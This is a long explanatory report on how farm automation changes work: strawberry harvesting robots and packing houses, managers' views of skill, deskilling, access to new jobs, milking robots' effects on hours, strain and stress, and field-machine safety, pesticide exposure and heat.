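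The switch to bulk trays changed the job more than the robot itself did. Strawberry pickers normally find the ripe fruit, judge its quality and pack it straight into the plastic box that goes to the shop. Harvest Bot's machine filled bulk trays instead, so picking and sorting became separate jobs, and the company built a refrigerated packing house where about six people sorted the berries on a conveyor. The company slowed development of the robot in early summer 2023. Although the robot failed commercially, growers kept the trays and the packing house because people who only pick are 40% to 50% faster, according to the company's figures.

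Scott considers the packing-house jobs less physically demanding. About half of the people who worked there in 2023 returned in 2024, and most of them otherwise worked in the fields. Scott takes this as a sign that the jobs were attractive, but gives no comparable return rate for field crews. The jobs may not last, because the company hoped to automate the sorting within two to three years, leaving people only to close the boxes.

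Scott interviewed managers, engineers and supervisors at Harvest Bot, but no growers or farm workers. Growers distrusted the research, and guest workers were hard to reach and might have feared retaliation. Scott's thesis is therefore much better evidence of how tasks changed than of how pickers experienced the change.

### What managers regard as skill

Which tasks a farm automates depends partly on which ones its managers think need skill. In 41 interviews in 2019 and 2020, New Zealand orchard and vineyard managers, owners, consultants and industry representatives talked about two kinds of expertise. Technical expertise covers rules and calculations people can learn through training, such as working out a fertiliser dose. Embodied expertise comes from experience in a particular place and is hard to put into words.

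The interviewees thought machines could take over technical work more easily, including their own. One vineyard manager had written down, step by step, how he decided which shoots to prune, so that a machine might learn to do it. Another imagined lying in bed with a screen that combined disease models, weather forecasts and accounts, and eventually having the machine do everything for him.

Managers who valued embodied expertise disagreed about who had it. Some thought people at every level of the farm did. One of them distinguished between a "steerer", who drives a tractor up and down the rows, and an "operator", who understands what is happening in the vineyard. He wanted to train operators, and told staff which treatments had worked and why. Managers who held this view wanted machines mainly for tiring tasks and basic calculations.

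Others saw embodied expertise mostly in the people in charge. A part-owner of an apple orchard said nothing could replace his father, who drove around every few days in peak summer to look under the trees and feel the soil. Another apple grower insisted that full automation would never be possible, but thought machines might eventually do the spraying, thinning, pruning, harvesting and checking for pests, which make up most of her seasonal workers' jobs.

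The robotics researcher Stavros Vougioukas told Hampton that robots will not match skilled farm workers "for the foreseeable future" at reaching through leaves, finding fruit and putting it in a bin undamaged. Robot makers have failed for decades to automate this work, yet some managers regard it as unskilled. If these managers treat seasonal work as unskilled because of who does it, they may overestimate how soon a machine can take it over and undervalue the people who do it now.

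The people interviewed in New Zealand described what they expected to happen. The interviews were part of a project to develop farm robots, so people interested in automation may have been more willing to take part. Legun and Burch (2021), in *Robot-ready*, found that New Zealand apple growers were already adapting their orchards and working practices in expectation of robots they didn't yet have. When a robotic apple harvester arrived for trials in 2019, growers found it slow and very loud, and many thought commercial use was a decade away, but most still expected such machines to play a part in the industry's future.

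### Do people lose skill or gain it?

Deskilling can mean that a job needs less skill than before, or that a person loses skill. The two don't always go together. When a self-steering tractor lets a grower hire someone who has never driven a tractor, the job needs less skill, but the new driver may be learning more than they did while picking. Similarly, in the strawberry packing house, neither the picker nor the sorter now has to know the whole job, though both may prefer the new arrangement.

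Farmers mostly report gains. One Australian farmer told Nettle and Ingram about an employee who arrived with only a truck licence and learned to make the digital maps that guide machinery. Other farmers said their employees had become more confident or took part in more decisions. In *Assessing the social impacts of Digital Agriculture Technology Solutions*, Bianchi, Corbo and colleagues (2025) tested a questionnaire on 60 farmers in 20 European countries and also found positive effects on work and learning. Prause's interviews in Germany also found gains in skills and no losses.

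These studies show that deskilling is not inevitable, at least for farmers and permanent staff. They provide much less evidence about other workers, and neither covers seasonal workers. Nettle and Ingram interviewed no employees, so the report about the map-maker comes from his employer. Bianchi and colleagues asked farmers to assess themselves, and farmers who have paid for a technology have some reason to think well of it.

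Even the favourable interviews contain hints of deskilling. An Australian dairy manager told Nettle and Ingram that "sometimes it takes away the thinking", which is welcome when it helps a less experienced employee do the job. But a beginner who always relies on the software may never learn to work without it. In fruit-packing sheds, farmers described jobs shifting from packers and quality checkers to software and machinery engineers, though the packers themselves did not necessarily become engineers.

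Software that recommends or makes decisions could affect farmers' own skills more than self-steering does, but few of these interviews deal with it. The farmers interviewed in 2023 for Nettle and Ingram's study mainly used satellite guidance, sensors, maps and animal tags, although a few had machine-learning tools for predicting pasture growth or grading fruit. In an article for a Choices series on new farm technology, Goldgaber and Mandalika raise both the risk of deskilling and the role of skilled workers in training AI.

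The manager who corrected the fruit cameras could do so because someone on the farm knew what a normal crop looked like. A successor who has only seen the cameras' figures might not notice that they are too high. So far this is more a plausible worry than a documented effect, and it would take years to show up, as experienced people retire.

### Who gets the new jobs

Growers often promise that technology will bring better jobs. In Marketplace's *California farmers reshape agriculture with cutting edge tech* (2025), a Central Valley farm manager said it was creating better-paid, "really interesting" jobs and would bring in the next generation. Whether current workers can get those jobs depends first on how many there are. At Harvest Bot, eight machines picked about as much per hour as eight average workers and needed one operator. If the grower had promoted one picker to operator, the other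 seven would still have had to stay in the follow-up crew, move to the packing house or find other work.

Permanent employees are better placed than seasonal workers to move into machine work. At the tree nursery in Hampton's report, the people who run the robotic potting line received training, and the maintenance manager said staff accepted the machines after some hesitation. On the tomato farm, the four people who plant with the machine are employees, while the 30 it replaced came through a contractor. A farm has little reason to train people who will work for someone else next month, and the contractor has little reason either, because the machine belongs to the farm.

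Informal training reinforces this advantage. All the farmers Nettle and Ingram interviewed had taught themselves to use the technology, and they trained their own employees because there were few formal courses. Relatives often learned first. On one farm a son taught himself to program the milking robots, and on another a son used drones to monitor crop trials. People who live on the farm can spend winter evenings learning the software, a chance that pickers lose when they move on to the next harvest.

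The *2022 Specialty Crop Automation Report* says field crews and their managers need training, and cites farmers who complained that some crews were not open to new methods. It suggests teaching workers about the benefits. But the strawberry pickers objected because following the robot meant picking less fruit for the same hours, a problem training would not have solved.

The head of a company that automates tractors told The Packer's *What Does the Future Hold for Labor in an Ag Tech World?* that some customers had stopped advertising for tractor drivers and now sought technology operators with video-game experience. This probably favours younger applicants over people who have driven tractors for decades. The nursery's maintenance manager told Hampton that many of his experienced workers were immigrants nearing retirement whose US-born children had other career plans. He hoped automation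 would attract some of those children. If it does, a family may benefit even though the older worker never gets the better job.

*What If Ag Tech Brings People In?* (AG Information Network of the West, 2026) reports that a survey by the University of California, Merced, found far more interest in agricultural technology training than in traditional farming programmes. But interest in a course doesn't show who can afford to take it or who gets a job afterwards.

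Limited schooling, language barriers and housing problems can make it hard for migrant farm workers to move into other work. Acevedo argues that education and housing are barriers for California farm workers, and that support from government, charities and community colleges leaves many gaps, and proposes that the state fund partnerships with organisations that already serve these workers.

Promoters of farm technology seldom ask farm workers what they want to learn. *Scarce, suffering, saved* drew on industry events and 26 interviews with investors, entrepreneurs and growers in California. It found that promoters describe workers as lucky to gain new skills but avoid involving them directly.

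There are very few figures on who gets promoted. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe individual farms or people's hopes, and don't compare workers by age, sex or migration status. Almost the only evidence on sex is a few anecdotes in which a son learns the new system. The evidence is therefore enough to say that permanent staff and younger, better-educated people have an advantage, but not to estimate how large it is.

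## Milking robots: hours, physical strain and stress

Dairy farmers in western and northern Europe began installing milking robots in the late 1990s, so researchers have had longer to study how these robots affect people's work than they have had for other farm robots. *Robots and transformations of work in farm* (Martin, Gasselin and colleagues, 2022) reviews 90 publications on farm robots and work, 60 of which deal only with milking robots.

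Most of this research comes from family farms, so its findings apply more to owners than to hired workers. Owners tend to buy robots to improve their working lives. In interviews on 26 Norwegian farms with robots, farmers most often said they had wanted a more flexible day and easier work, and nobody mentioned higher profits. It is therefore fair to judge the robots by their effects on hours, strain and stress.

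### The working day before and after

On most farms without a robot, someone has to milk twice a day, every day, at roughly the same times. The milker brings the cows in, then cleans each cow's teats and attaches the cups. She also sees every animal up close and can notice a swollen udder, a limp or signs that a cow is ready to breed. The family's meals, school events and holidays have to fit around the milkings.

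Cows come to a milking robot one at a time, day and night, and the farmer often starts the day by looking at a screen. In November 2026, Walsroder Zeitung's *Roboter melken und impfen Kühe* described a German farmer who knows before he enters the barn how much his cows have eaten, drunk, walked, lain down and chewed the cud.

Some cows don't come to the robot often enough, so the software lists them and a person has to fetch them. Macmillan (2026), in *Tips to minimise fetch cows in a free-access robot system*, says farmers need to check this list regularly even when their herds have settled into the routine. Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016), in *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*, found that three quarters of farmers with one milking stall fetched fewer than five cows a day, and nearly all the others fetched between five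 and ten.

Someone also has to clean the robot, its cups and its hoses with water and a brush several times a day, and carry away milk the robot has kept separate, such as the first milk after calving. Young cows may need training before they will use the machine. Calves, feed and bedding still need attention, and one study in Martin and colleagues' review found that farms with robots spent more time on feeding and cleaning the stalls where cows lie.

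The most unpopular new task is answering alarms. If a cow kicks off the cups or a part fails, the software rates how serious the problem is. It lists minor faults for later and calls the farmer's phone about serious ones at any hour. The farmer can fix some of these from home over the internet but has to go to the barn for others.

Milking robots give farmers more choice about when to do most of their work. Norwegian farmers described going to a child's activity before going to the barn, or coming indoors at two when school finished. In Karasek's demand-control model, this counts as greater control over the work. But some demands now arrive without warning, which rarely happened when milking started at five each day.

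### Does a robot save working time?

Martin and colleagues published their method before they began the review, which made it harder to adjust the rules to suit the results. They searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for publications up to December 2021 about robots, farming and work. Two reviewers screened the abstracts independently and disagreed on only 3.8% of them. They discarded 2,283 records and examined the other 146 more closely. They kept publications that covered a machine meeting their definition of a robot, dealt with work, and studied it on the farm rather than in the economy as a whole. That left 53 publications, whose reference lists led them to another 37.

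Fifteen of the 90 publications reported on working time after farms adopted a milking robot. Nine found that it fell, with measured reductions ranging from 20% to 62%. One study that Martin and colleagues consider robust found no significant difference. The other five relied on people's perceptions of their own hours, and three found no change while two found an increase.

More of the 15 studies found in the robot's favour than against it, but Martin and colleagues judged that none was good enough to settle the question. Only two made clear whether they had measured work with the cows or work on the whole farm. A researcher who times only the milking will find a large saving even if the farmer spends all the saved time on feeding. Only one study counted the time spent dealing with alarms, and no more than two separated family members from employees.

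Some studies had no figures from before the robot arrived and compared farms with robots to farms without them. These comparisons may suffer from selection bias, because the two groups may already have differed. A farmer who can borrow enough for a robot may also have a newer barn and better feeding equipment, which save time however the cows are milked. The timing of a study also affects its results, because the first few months include the weeks people spend training cows and learning the software.

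Martin and colleagues also criticise an earlier calculation that put the average saving at 28%. It averaged published figures from very different farms and left out studies that had found no saving or longer hours.

Martin and colleagues judged the five studies based on perceptions to be stronger than the rest, although none was strong enough. They are also the ones that found no time saving. But perceived hours can also mislead. A farmer who checks her phone at dinner and gets up once in the night may feel that she never stops working, even if she works fewer hours in total than before. There is fairly good evidence that robots reduce the time people spend on milking, but much weaker evidence that they shorten the farmer's week. Martin and colleagues conclude that robots rearrange work more than they reduce it.

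### How a growing herd uses up the saving

A milking robot can reduce the work per cow without shortening the working week, because farms often add cows when they install a robot. In a hypothetical example, a family has 60 cows that each take 40 hours of work a year, or 2,400 hours in all. With a robot, the work per cow falls by 30% to 28 hours, but the herd grows to 85, so the total is 2,380 hours. The family produces much more milk per hour of work but saves only 20 hours a year, or less than half an hour a week.

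The herd growth that cancels a saving is easy to calculate. If s is the share of work saved on each cow, total hours stay the same when:

herd growth = s ÷ (1 − s)

A 20% saving in labour time per cow disappears once the herd grows by 25%, and a 30% saving disappears once it grows by about 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). The largest saving in the review, 62%, would disappear only if the herd grew by 163%, so a farmer who saved that much on all work would almost certainly have a shorter week.

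Farms grow mainly to pay for the robot. It usually comes with a new or rebuilt barn, and the surest way to repay the loan is to sell more milk. A single robot can also milk 60 to 70 cows, more than many small farms have, and the cost per cow is higher when the robot is underused.

The 26 Norwegian farms increased their milk quotas, which limit how much milk a farm may produce, by an average of 79%. If their herds had grown by the same percentage, the extra cows would have cancelled a saving of up to 44% in working time per cow. The herds probably grew by less, since each cow also gave more milk. Farmers said they spent about as much time in the barn as before but more time outdoors, because a larger herd needs more feed and produces more manure to spread. In a Canadian study, the median herd grew only from 77 to 85 cows after the robot arrived, which would cancel a saving of about 9%. Robots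 could therefore shorten the working week on the Canadian farms but lengthen it on the Norwegian ones.

The average Norwegian dairy herd almost doubled between 2000 and 2018, from 14.4 to 27.9 cows, while the number of dairy farms fell from about 21,000 to fewer than 9,000. Changes to the quota rules made this possible, but the researchers who interviewed the 26 farms see it largely as an unintended result of many families buying robots to make their lives easier.

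A farmer can avoid some of this by leaving part of the robot's capacity unused. One Norwegian farmer kept 40 to 50 cows on a robot that could have milked 60 to 70, and accepted a lower income in return for free time and a machine that didn't have to run all day and night. In Norwegian research summarised by Martin and colleagues, farmers with robots were more satisfied with their working day, safety and working environment than farmers with conventional milking, but robot users with larger herds had less flexibility and were less satisfied. In another study in the review, 91% of farmers with below-average herds were satisfied with the robot, compared with 58% of those with larger herds.

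### Physical strain

The evidence on physical strain is much less divided. Karttunen and colleagues sent an online survey to every Finnish dairy farm with a milking robot in 2014 and received 228 usable answers, a response rate of about 25%. Everyone in the analysis ran a farm and had previously milked with a conventional system. Compared with that system, 98.2% said the robot had reduced physical strain, and nobody said it had increased it. They reported the largest reductions in the knees, hands, forearms and shoulders, probably because conventional milking means reaching under one cow after another.

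The remaining strain comes mostly from tasks around the robot. About two thirds of the farmers found handling the separated milk physically tiring. On 85.5% of the farms, someone carried it away in buckets that weigh 20 kilograms or more when full, although a pipe could carry it to a larger container. Daily cleaning strained 42.5% of the farmers, and managing the movement of cows to and from the robot strained 28.5%.

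About 94% of the farmers also said the robot had reduced the risk of injury, mainly because they no longer worked right beside the cows' hooves. However, most saw no improvement in the safety of walking among loose cows. When Karttunen and colleagues asked what was still dangerous, the most common answer by far was training cows, including young ones, to use the robot, since a person may have to push a frightened animal weighing several hundred kilograms into a narrow stall.

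These are farmers' opinions, not medical records, and they rely on memory for the comparison with the past. Robot importers forwarded the survey to their own customers, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to reply. The new barns also complicate the comparison. About nine in ten respondents had previously milked with a pipeline system, which in Finland usually meant going from cow to cow in a barn where the animals were tied up. Some of the relief probably came from leaving that barn, and a modern milking parlour might have provided part of the same relief without a robot. But a robot takes over the movement that wears out milkers' shoulders and hands, so the new building is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

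### Where the stress comes from

Farmers are much more divided about stress. In the Finnish survey, 47.8% felt less mental stress with the robot than with their old system, 31.6% felt more and 19.7% noticed no difference. Most said that milking had become less monotonous, repetitive and hurried. But 93.4% named at least one thing about the robot that caused them stress, so many of those who felt less stress overall evidently still found some part of working with it stressful.

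Martin and colleagues found four sources of stress in the research: managing the system and its data, a lack of skilled people, being constantly on call, and debt. The first three fit the term technostress, which researchers use for stress caused by using digital technology. Debt would also cause stress for a farmer who had borrowed the same amount for a conventional parlour.

Managing the data from a milking robot is tiring because the robot records far more than a person milking by hand would. For *Farm operators' experiences of advanced technology and automation in Swedish agriculture*, Lunner-Kolstrup and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten people on four large farms. Six of the ten worked on dairy farms with more than 300 cows each. One owner said "you are more tired in your head after a working day". The dairy farmers valued the figures but found them hard to interpret. The robot measures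 the milk's electrical conductivity, which can reveal an udder infection early. Conductivity varies among healthy cows, so the farmers often had to adjust the warning level for individual animals to keep the robot from separating good milk. They also had to re-enter records because their software couldn't exchange data with the programs used by advisers and government agencies.

The lack of skilled help matters most when the farmer wants to go away. Finnish dairy farmers have a legal right to a relief worker during their annual holiday, which was 26 days in 2016, and 95% of the farms in the survey used one. But 67.6% of the farmers found it stressful to trust relief workers or employees with the robot. Some Norwegian farmers had expected that finding a substitute would be easier once nobody had to milk, but they found it harder. Far fewer people can restart a robot than can milk cows, so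 a farmer may spend part of a holiday explaining over the phone how to restart it.

Night alarms caused stress for 71.5% of the Finnish farmers, more than any other issue, although 87.3% of the farms had few or none in a typical month. Someone also has to keep a phone within reach and be able to get to the barn on nights without alarms. About half of the farmers named this constant standby as a separate source of stress. A few were thinking of going back to a milking parlour, partly because standby had become too much for one person.

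Most of the evidence on debt is indirect. The Finnish farmers mentioned high repair and maintenance costs, and farms in Norway were under pressure to expand to repay the loan. Debt also makes the other problems harder to fix, because a farmer who needs the income from every cow can't easily run the robot below capacity or pay someone to share on-call duty.

It is unclear whether stress fades with experience. The Swedish farmers remembered the first months as difficult and frustrating, until people and cows got used to the system. In Finland, however, 71.4% of farmers who had installed their robot in the year of the survey reported less stress, compared with 45.5% of those who had owned one for longer. New owners may still have been enjoying their freedom from milking, while longer-term owners may have grown used to that freedom but not to the alarms. Newer robots may also have been more reliable.

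### What farmers can do about it

The Swedish farmers wanted to choose which faults would trigger a call and which could wait until morning. This would reduce unnecessary calls, but someone would still have to be on duty for serious faults. Both dairy farms also kept a large stock of spare parts, so that a small broken component wouldn't stop the milking until a technician arrived.

Farmers can deal with the problem more directly by sharing standby duty. Lunner-Kolstrup and colleagues suggest that neighbouring farms take turns covering from ten at night to six in the morning, or that large farms employ someone round the clock. A rota among four farms would give each farmer three undisturbed nights out of four. It would work best if the farms were close together and used the same make of robot, and each farmer would have to trust the others in their barn.

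Training helps people handle the data and eases the lack of skilled workers. Norwegian studies in Martin and colleagues' review found that training and good advice could reduce technostress and make the switch to a robot more successful. Many farms could begin with written instructions. Among the Finnish farmers who were uneasy about leaving the robot to others, nearly one in five gave those workers few or no written instructions.

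The Swedish researchers also recommend that owners decide when their working day starts and ends, since some tasks can wait until tomorrow. Milking used to determine those hours. Owners on both dairy farms said they now worked longer because there was always something more to do in the barn.

### Are robot users in better mental health?

In Canada, the claim that farmers with robots are less stressed than other farmers can be traced to a one-page conference abstract, *Mental health of dairy farmers using robotic milking systems*. In it, King, Matson and DeVries (2020) wrote that robot users "may be experiencing less stress, anxiety, and depression than other farmers". They surveyed 34 Ontario dairy farmers, all of whom had robots, and compared the results with a separate national survey of farmers of all kinds.

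*Connecting farmer mental health with cow health and welfare on dairy farms* (King, Matson and DeVries, 2021) reports that 27% of the Ontario farmers had probable anxiety, compared with 33% in the national survey, and 9% had probable depression, compared with 15%. In a group of 34, each gap amounts to about two people. But five of the eight women in the Ontario group had probable anxiety, a higher rate than among women nationally.

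The main problem with comparing the two surveys is that the national one covered other kinds of farming, so we can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of being a dairy farmer. Canada plans its milk production and regulates milk prices, so dairy farmers may have had steadier incomes than grain or beef farmers, with or without a robot. King and colleagues argue that the comparison is reasonable because farmers with more free time or better mental health may have been more likely to answer either survey, but that doesn't account for the difference in farm types.

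King and colleagues designed the study to examine how the mental health of robot users relates to the health of their cows. On the 28 farms in the final analysis, farmers with more severely lame cows were more stressed and anxious. Stressed farmers may look after their cows less well, lame cows may cause stress, or something else, such as money trouble, may cause both. Farmers who worked mostly alone had higher scores for anxiety and depression. Farmers who fed their cows automatically scored about 6.5 points lower on a 40-point stress scale than those who mixed and delivered feed by tractor, but only seven farms had automatic feeding.

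Tambadou's master's thesis (2024), *Using quantitative methods to understand how dairy farmer wellbeing connects to farm management*, offers a better comparison. For the thesis, which King supervised, 115 dairy farmers in western Canada and Ontario filled in standard questionnaires; 47 had milking robots and 68 milked conventionally.

| Average score | With robots | Conventional milking |
|---|---|---|
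| Stress (0–40) | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| Anxiety (0–21) | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Depression (0–27) | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Resilience (0–40, higher is better) | 28.1 | 28.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The survey was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it didn't follow the farmers from before they bought their robots. But it compares dairy farmers with other dairy farmers, and its results don't support the claim from Ontario. Tambadou also found no link between mental health and automatic feeding.

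The answers about sleep favoured robots, despite the complaints about night alarms. About 54% of robot users slept seven to eight hours a night, compared with about 33% of the others, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Farmers who don't have to get up for an early milking may gain more sleep over a month than they lose to a few alarms.

Other parts of farm life were much more closely linked to stress. Farmers who said they had a healthy work-life balance averaged about 14 on the stress scale, while those who said they didn't averaged 21. Nearly half of the farmers said their workload was a source of stress fairly often or very often, and about 42% said the same of farm finances. Only about 15% said it of learning and introducing new technology. A robot is therefore likely to affect a farmer's mental health mostly by changing workload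 and debt, which is another reason herd growth matters.

Farmers can also ease the milking routine without a robot by milking less often. In *Quantitative methodologies to assess sleep, wellbeing and physical health in dairy farm workplaces*, Eastwood, Edwards and colleagues (2025) had nine people on three New Zealand farms wear a sensor ring at night for 119 days during the busy calving season. Those on farms that milked twice a day slept less than those on a farm that milked three times every two days. With so few people, and only one farm on the lighter schedule, the difference may have had other causes. But the method is promising for research on robots, because researchers could match the sleep records with the robot's alarm log instead of asking farmers how badly they slept.

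### Less time among the cows

People who no longer milk also lose their regular contact with each cow, so they have to find another time to look for illness. On many farms, they start with the data and then go to see the animals the software has flagged. The Swedish farmers agreed that the software's lists were helpful but did not replace walking through the barn.

The studies in Martin and colleagues' review differ on whether milking robots make farmers more distant from their animals. In several, farmers spent less time interacting with their cows. One researcher worried that farmers would come to see a cow as a product or a set of measurements. In other studies, cows became less afraid of people, perhaps because nobody herded them to milking twice a day. Farmers also began to think more about individual cows and less about the herd, and to call a cow "lazy" if she didn't visit the robot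 on her own.

How people feel about milking robots depends partly on why they liked the job, so a robot can improve the work for one member of a family and make it worse for another. In a 1992 study, when milking robots were barely on the market, dairy workers who saw themselves mainly as livestock people found the prospect of automatic milking more demeaning than those who liked machinery. More recent research found that some farmers lost interest in their profession as their traditional skills became less important, while others felt they had more control over the herd.

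### Owners take the alarms, employees keep the hours

Owners and employees can experience the same robot very differently. On the Swedish dairy farms, the owners' working day no longer had a clear beginning or end, but employees still had fixed hours, which the managers considered important for staff welfare. Research cited by Martin and colleagues describes a similar division, with employees working during the day and the owner dealing with alarms day and night. One farmer managed to take holidays by flying with the family to the United States, where the time difference meant that the farm's night alarms came in the evening.

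The owner chose the robot and gets most of the flexibility, but is also on call, carries the debt and depends on the supplier's technicians. An employee who used to milk at dawn may get a normal working day. This is nearly the reverse of the usual fear about automation, that the owner gains free time and the employee gets the stress. But it depends on the owner being willing to stay on call, and nothing in the technology prevents an owner from giving that duty to an employee. Whether the employee would then be better off would depend on how many nights they had to cover and whether they were paid for them.

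Milking robots also change the tasks: an employee who mainly attached milking cups now observes the animals, reads the lists, fetches cows and handles minor faults. One study in the review describes this as a change from milker to stockperson, and farms can use such jobs to attract more skilled workers. But people who struggle to read and use the data may be excluded, even if they are good with cows.

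Hardly any of this evidence comes from employees. The two Swedish employees were young men with agricultural training who worked on well-equipped farms, so they were probably among the people best placed to benefit. In Finland, Karttunen and colleagues surveyed only farm owners. Almost half of the farms had hired dairy workers, and most owners said the robot had made it easier for those workers to stay healthy and avoid injury.

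## Injuries, strain and exposure when machines take over field work

Finnish dairy farmers said milking robots had made their work safer mainly by moving them away from the cows' hooves. Field machines can also make work safer by taking people off ladders, out of the spray or out of the tractor seat. The benefit depends on how people get hurt now and on the danger the machine poses to anyone who still works near it.

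### How people die and get hurt on farms

In the United States, 475 people died at work in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting in 2024, a rate of 20.9 per 100,000 full-time workers, according to official figures reported by the trade news site Construction Dive. The rate for all US workers was 3.3, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). Logging and commercial fishing are especially dangerous, so the rate for farming alone is probably lower than 20.9.

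The census counted 151 deaths among agricultural workers in 2024, almost the same as the 148 in 2020. The count leaves out most people who run farms, because the bureau classes them as managers.

The bureau's main release gives causes of death only for all industries together, but those figures still indicate the most deaths that some machines could prevent. In 2024, 98 people died when a vehicle overturned off the road. Even if all of them had been on farm tractors, they would make up only about a fifth of the 475. Another 213 people died when running machinery struck, caught or crushed them, and 666 died in falls to a lower level, but many of these people worked in factories or on building sites.

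Non-fatal injuries are far more common than deaths and harder to count. The bureau estimates them from a separate survey of employers, which leaves out self-employed people and farms with fewer than 11 employees. Guest workers may also be afraid to report injuries. Official statistics are therefore weakest on the back and shoulder strain that harvest aids could reduce, because these injuries are rarely fatal.

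### Lifting, stooping and ladders

An apple picker who uses a ladder carries it from tree to tree, climbs it, fills a bag hanging from her shoulders and climbs down with the weight. A picker on a platform needs neither the ladder nor the heavy bag, because she stands level with the fruit and puts it on a conveyor. But she may spend the whole shift reaching sideways from one spot, and she can still fall off the platform. Moving crops indoors can also bring back work at height. Howard and Lincoln point out that researchers have barely studied this risk in vertical farms, where plants grow in tall stacks.

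In *A strawberry harvest-aiding system with crop-transport collaborative robots*, Peng, Vougioukas and colleagues (2022) tested crop-carrying robots during commercial strawberry harvests. With one robot for every three pickers, the time pickers spent not picking fell by about 60%, and harvesting efficiency rose by about 10%. These figures measure output, so they don't show whether the robots reduced pickers' back pain.

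Robots that carry trays could make pickers stoop for longer. Suppose a strawberry picker works ten hours and spends 15% of that time walking with trays. If a robot removes 60% of the walking, she gains 54 minutes. If she spends them picking, her time bent over the plants rises from 8.5 hours to 9.4, and she loses some of the walking that let her straighten up. She would earn more under a piece rate. An employer could avoid the extra strain by turning part of the saved time into paid breaks.

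Weeding machines affect strain differently, by cutting the hours people spend hoeing. A farm that needs 70% less hand-weeding, as in the earlier spinach example, would probably have fewer back injuries in total, even if each remaining hour were just as hard on the back. But a worker who spends the freed hours weeding another farm gets no relief, so a fall in injuries on one farm doesn't prove that the job has become safer.

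Growers report less physical strain. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower on California's Central Coast, told state regulators that driverless tractors had reduced "back-breaking work" and that his staff loved them, according to Agri-Pulse, a farm-policy news service. He was arguing for looser rules, and testimony from the staff themselves would have been better evidence.

### Pesticides

Workers can come into contact with a pesticide when they measure out the concentrate, mix it with water and fill the tank, when they drive the sprayer, and when they clean it and unblock the nozzles. Others may touch treated leaves or breathe spray that drifts from the next field.

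A camera-guided sprayer that treats only the weeds uses less pesticide, so workers have less to mix and load. Someone still has to fill a driverless sprayer. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) reports that GUSS, a maker of driverless orchard sprayers, says one person in a pickup truck can monitor up to eight of them and pause them with a signal from a vest. If one worker also filled all eight, that worker might handle more concentrate in a day than a driver who filled only one tank.

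The benefit also depends on what the machine replaces. A driver in a sealed cab with a good air filter already has some protection, while one on an open tractor may have only a mask and suit. Jacobs argued that driverless sprayers keep people out of those suits and away from the chemicals. The tractor maker Monarch went further in a petition to California regulators, describing driverless operation as a way of significantly reducing, "if not eliminating," workers' exposure, Agri-Pulse reported in 2022. That is plausible for the former driver, but not for whoever mixes the chemicals.

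Researchers can check such claims by putting absorbent patches on workers' clothes or testing their urine for breakdown products of the pesticide. For a fair comparison, they would need to follow everyone who handles the chemical through a whole day, including whoever mixes it and whoever clears blocked nozzles.

Workers can also be exposed to pesticide when drones do the spraying. The pilot doesn't sit in the spray, but usually stands outdoors without a cab. Drones carry small tanks, so someone has to refill them often, and farms often use a stronger mix to make each flight worthwhile. A California law lets the state's pesticide department update the rules for drone spraying by licensed applicators, according to California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026).

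Some robots treat vines with ultraviolet light instead of spray. On a 200-acre organic vineyard in Mendocino County, California, six electric robots shine ultraviolet (UV-C) lamps on the vines at night to damage the DNA of mildew, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Nobody has to handle sulfur, a common treatment that irritates eyes and skin. But UV-C can burn eyes and skin, so people have to keep away from the lamps.

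### Rollovers and run-overs

A driverless tractor can still overturn on a slope, but no driver is aboard to be hurt. For this reason, Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called driverless vehicles "the ultimate engineering control," according to Agri-Pulse's 2022 account of a state hearing. An engineering control is a safety measure built into equipment, such as a guard or a roll bar, and it works even when people are careless.

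Little's argument is sound for the driver. But a roll-over frame and a seat belt prevent most deaths when a tractor overturns, so the danger is greatest on old tractors without them. A farm that can afford a driverless tractor could usually afford a new conventional one with a frame. The farms with the most dangerous tractors will probably be the last to buy driverless ones, and they could save lives sooner by fitting frames to the tractors they already have.

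Automation could make field work safer or more dangerous for people on foot. Drivers get tired, look behind them at the implement and sometimes run over people they haven't seen. A machine with cameras on every side doesn't get tired, but it may fail to recognise a person whom a driver would have noticed. The danger also depends on the machine's weight and speed. The vineyard robots weigh about 900 pounds each, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and sprayer. If a machine takes one second to react, it travels about 0.9 metres before braking when moving at 2 miles an hour, and about 3.6 metres at 8 miles an hour.

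### Heat

The US census recorded 53 deaths at work from extreme temperatures, including cold, across all industries in 2024. HRMorning's *New Report*, a summary of a report by the union federation AFL-CIO, gives an estimate of 530 deaths from heat alone. The census figure may be lower partly because it excludes deaths from illness unless an injury led to them, so a fatal heart attack on a hot afternoon may not count.

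Machines can reduce heat exposure by moving work into the night or into an air-conditioned cab. Harvest aids are less certain to help, because the people using them still do physical work, and muscles turn most of the energy they use into heat. In *Impacts of weather, work rate, hydration, and clothing in heat-related illness in California farmworkers*, Vega-Arroyo, Mitchell and colleagues (2019) tracked nearly 600 workers with activity monitors and swallowed temperature sensors. They found that working faster and hotter weather both raised the chance of a dangerously high body temperature.

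A picker who no longer carries trays may therefore stay cooler if she keeps the same pace and rests more, but not if she picks faster. The crew following the strawberry robot, for example, moved about 25% faster than usual. Pace targets can add to the danger from heat, especially if workers skip water breaks to meet them.

Night work is cooler, but people see less and lose sleep, so it suits a robot that needs one supervisor better than a conveyor that needs a full crew. The Dutch union consultant who complained about lamp-lit blueberry machines was describing crews who avoided the sun but worked through the night.

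### Jams, repairs and people the sensors miss

A machine that is safe in normal operation can injure a worker who is clearing a jam. When a branch catches in a conveyor and stops the machine, a worker may reach in to pull the branch out. If the power is still on, the machine may start again as soon as the branch comes free. A supervisor watching a screen elsewhere may also restart the machine, seeing only that it has stopped. The worker can prevent both by switching off the power and locking the switch before reaching in, but this takes a few minutes that a crew on piece rates may not want to lose.

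Repairs expose more people to moving parts, high-voltage batteries and pressurized hydraulic hoses. Employees at TopFlavor Farms had to keep fixing the drive system of their self-driving weeder. Howard and Lincoln cite a forecast that the number of farm equipment operators in the US would grow by 13% between 2020 and 2030, compared with 2% for agricultural employment overall. If that happens, a growing share of farm workers will face machinery hazards.

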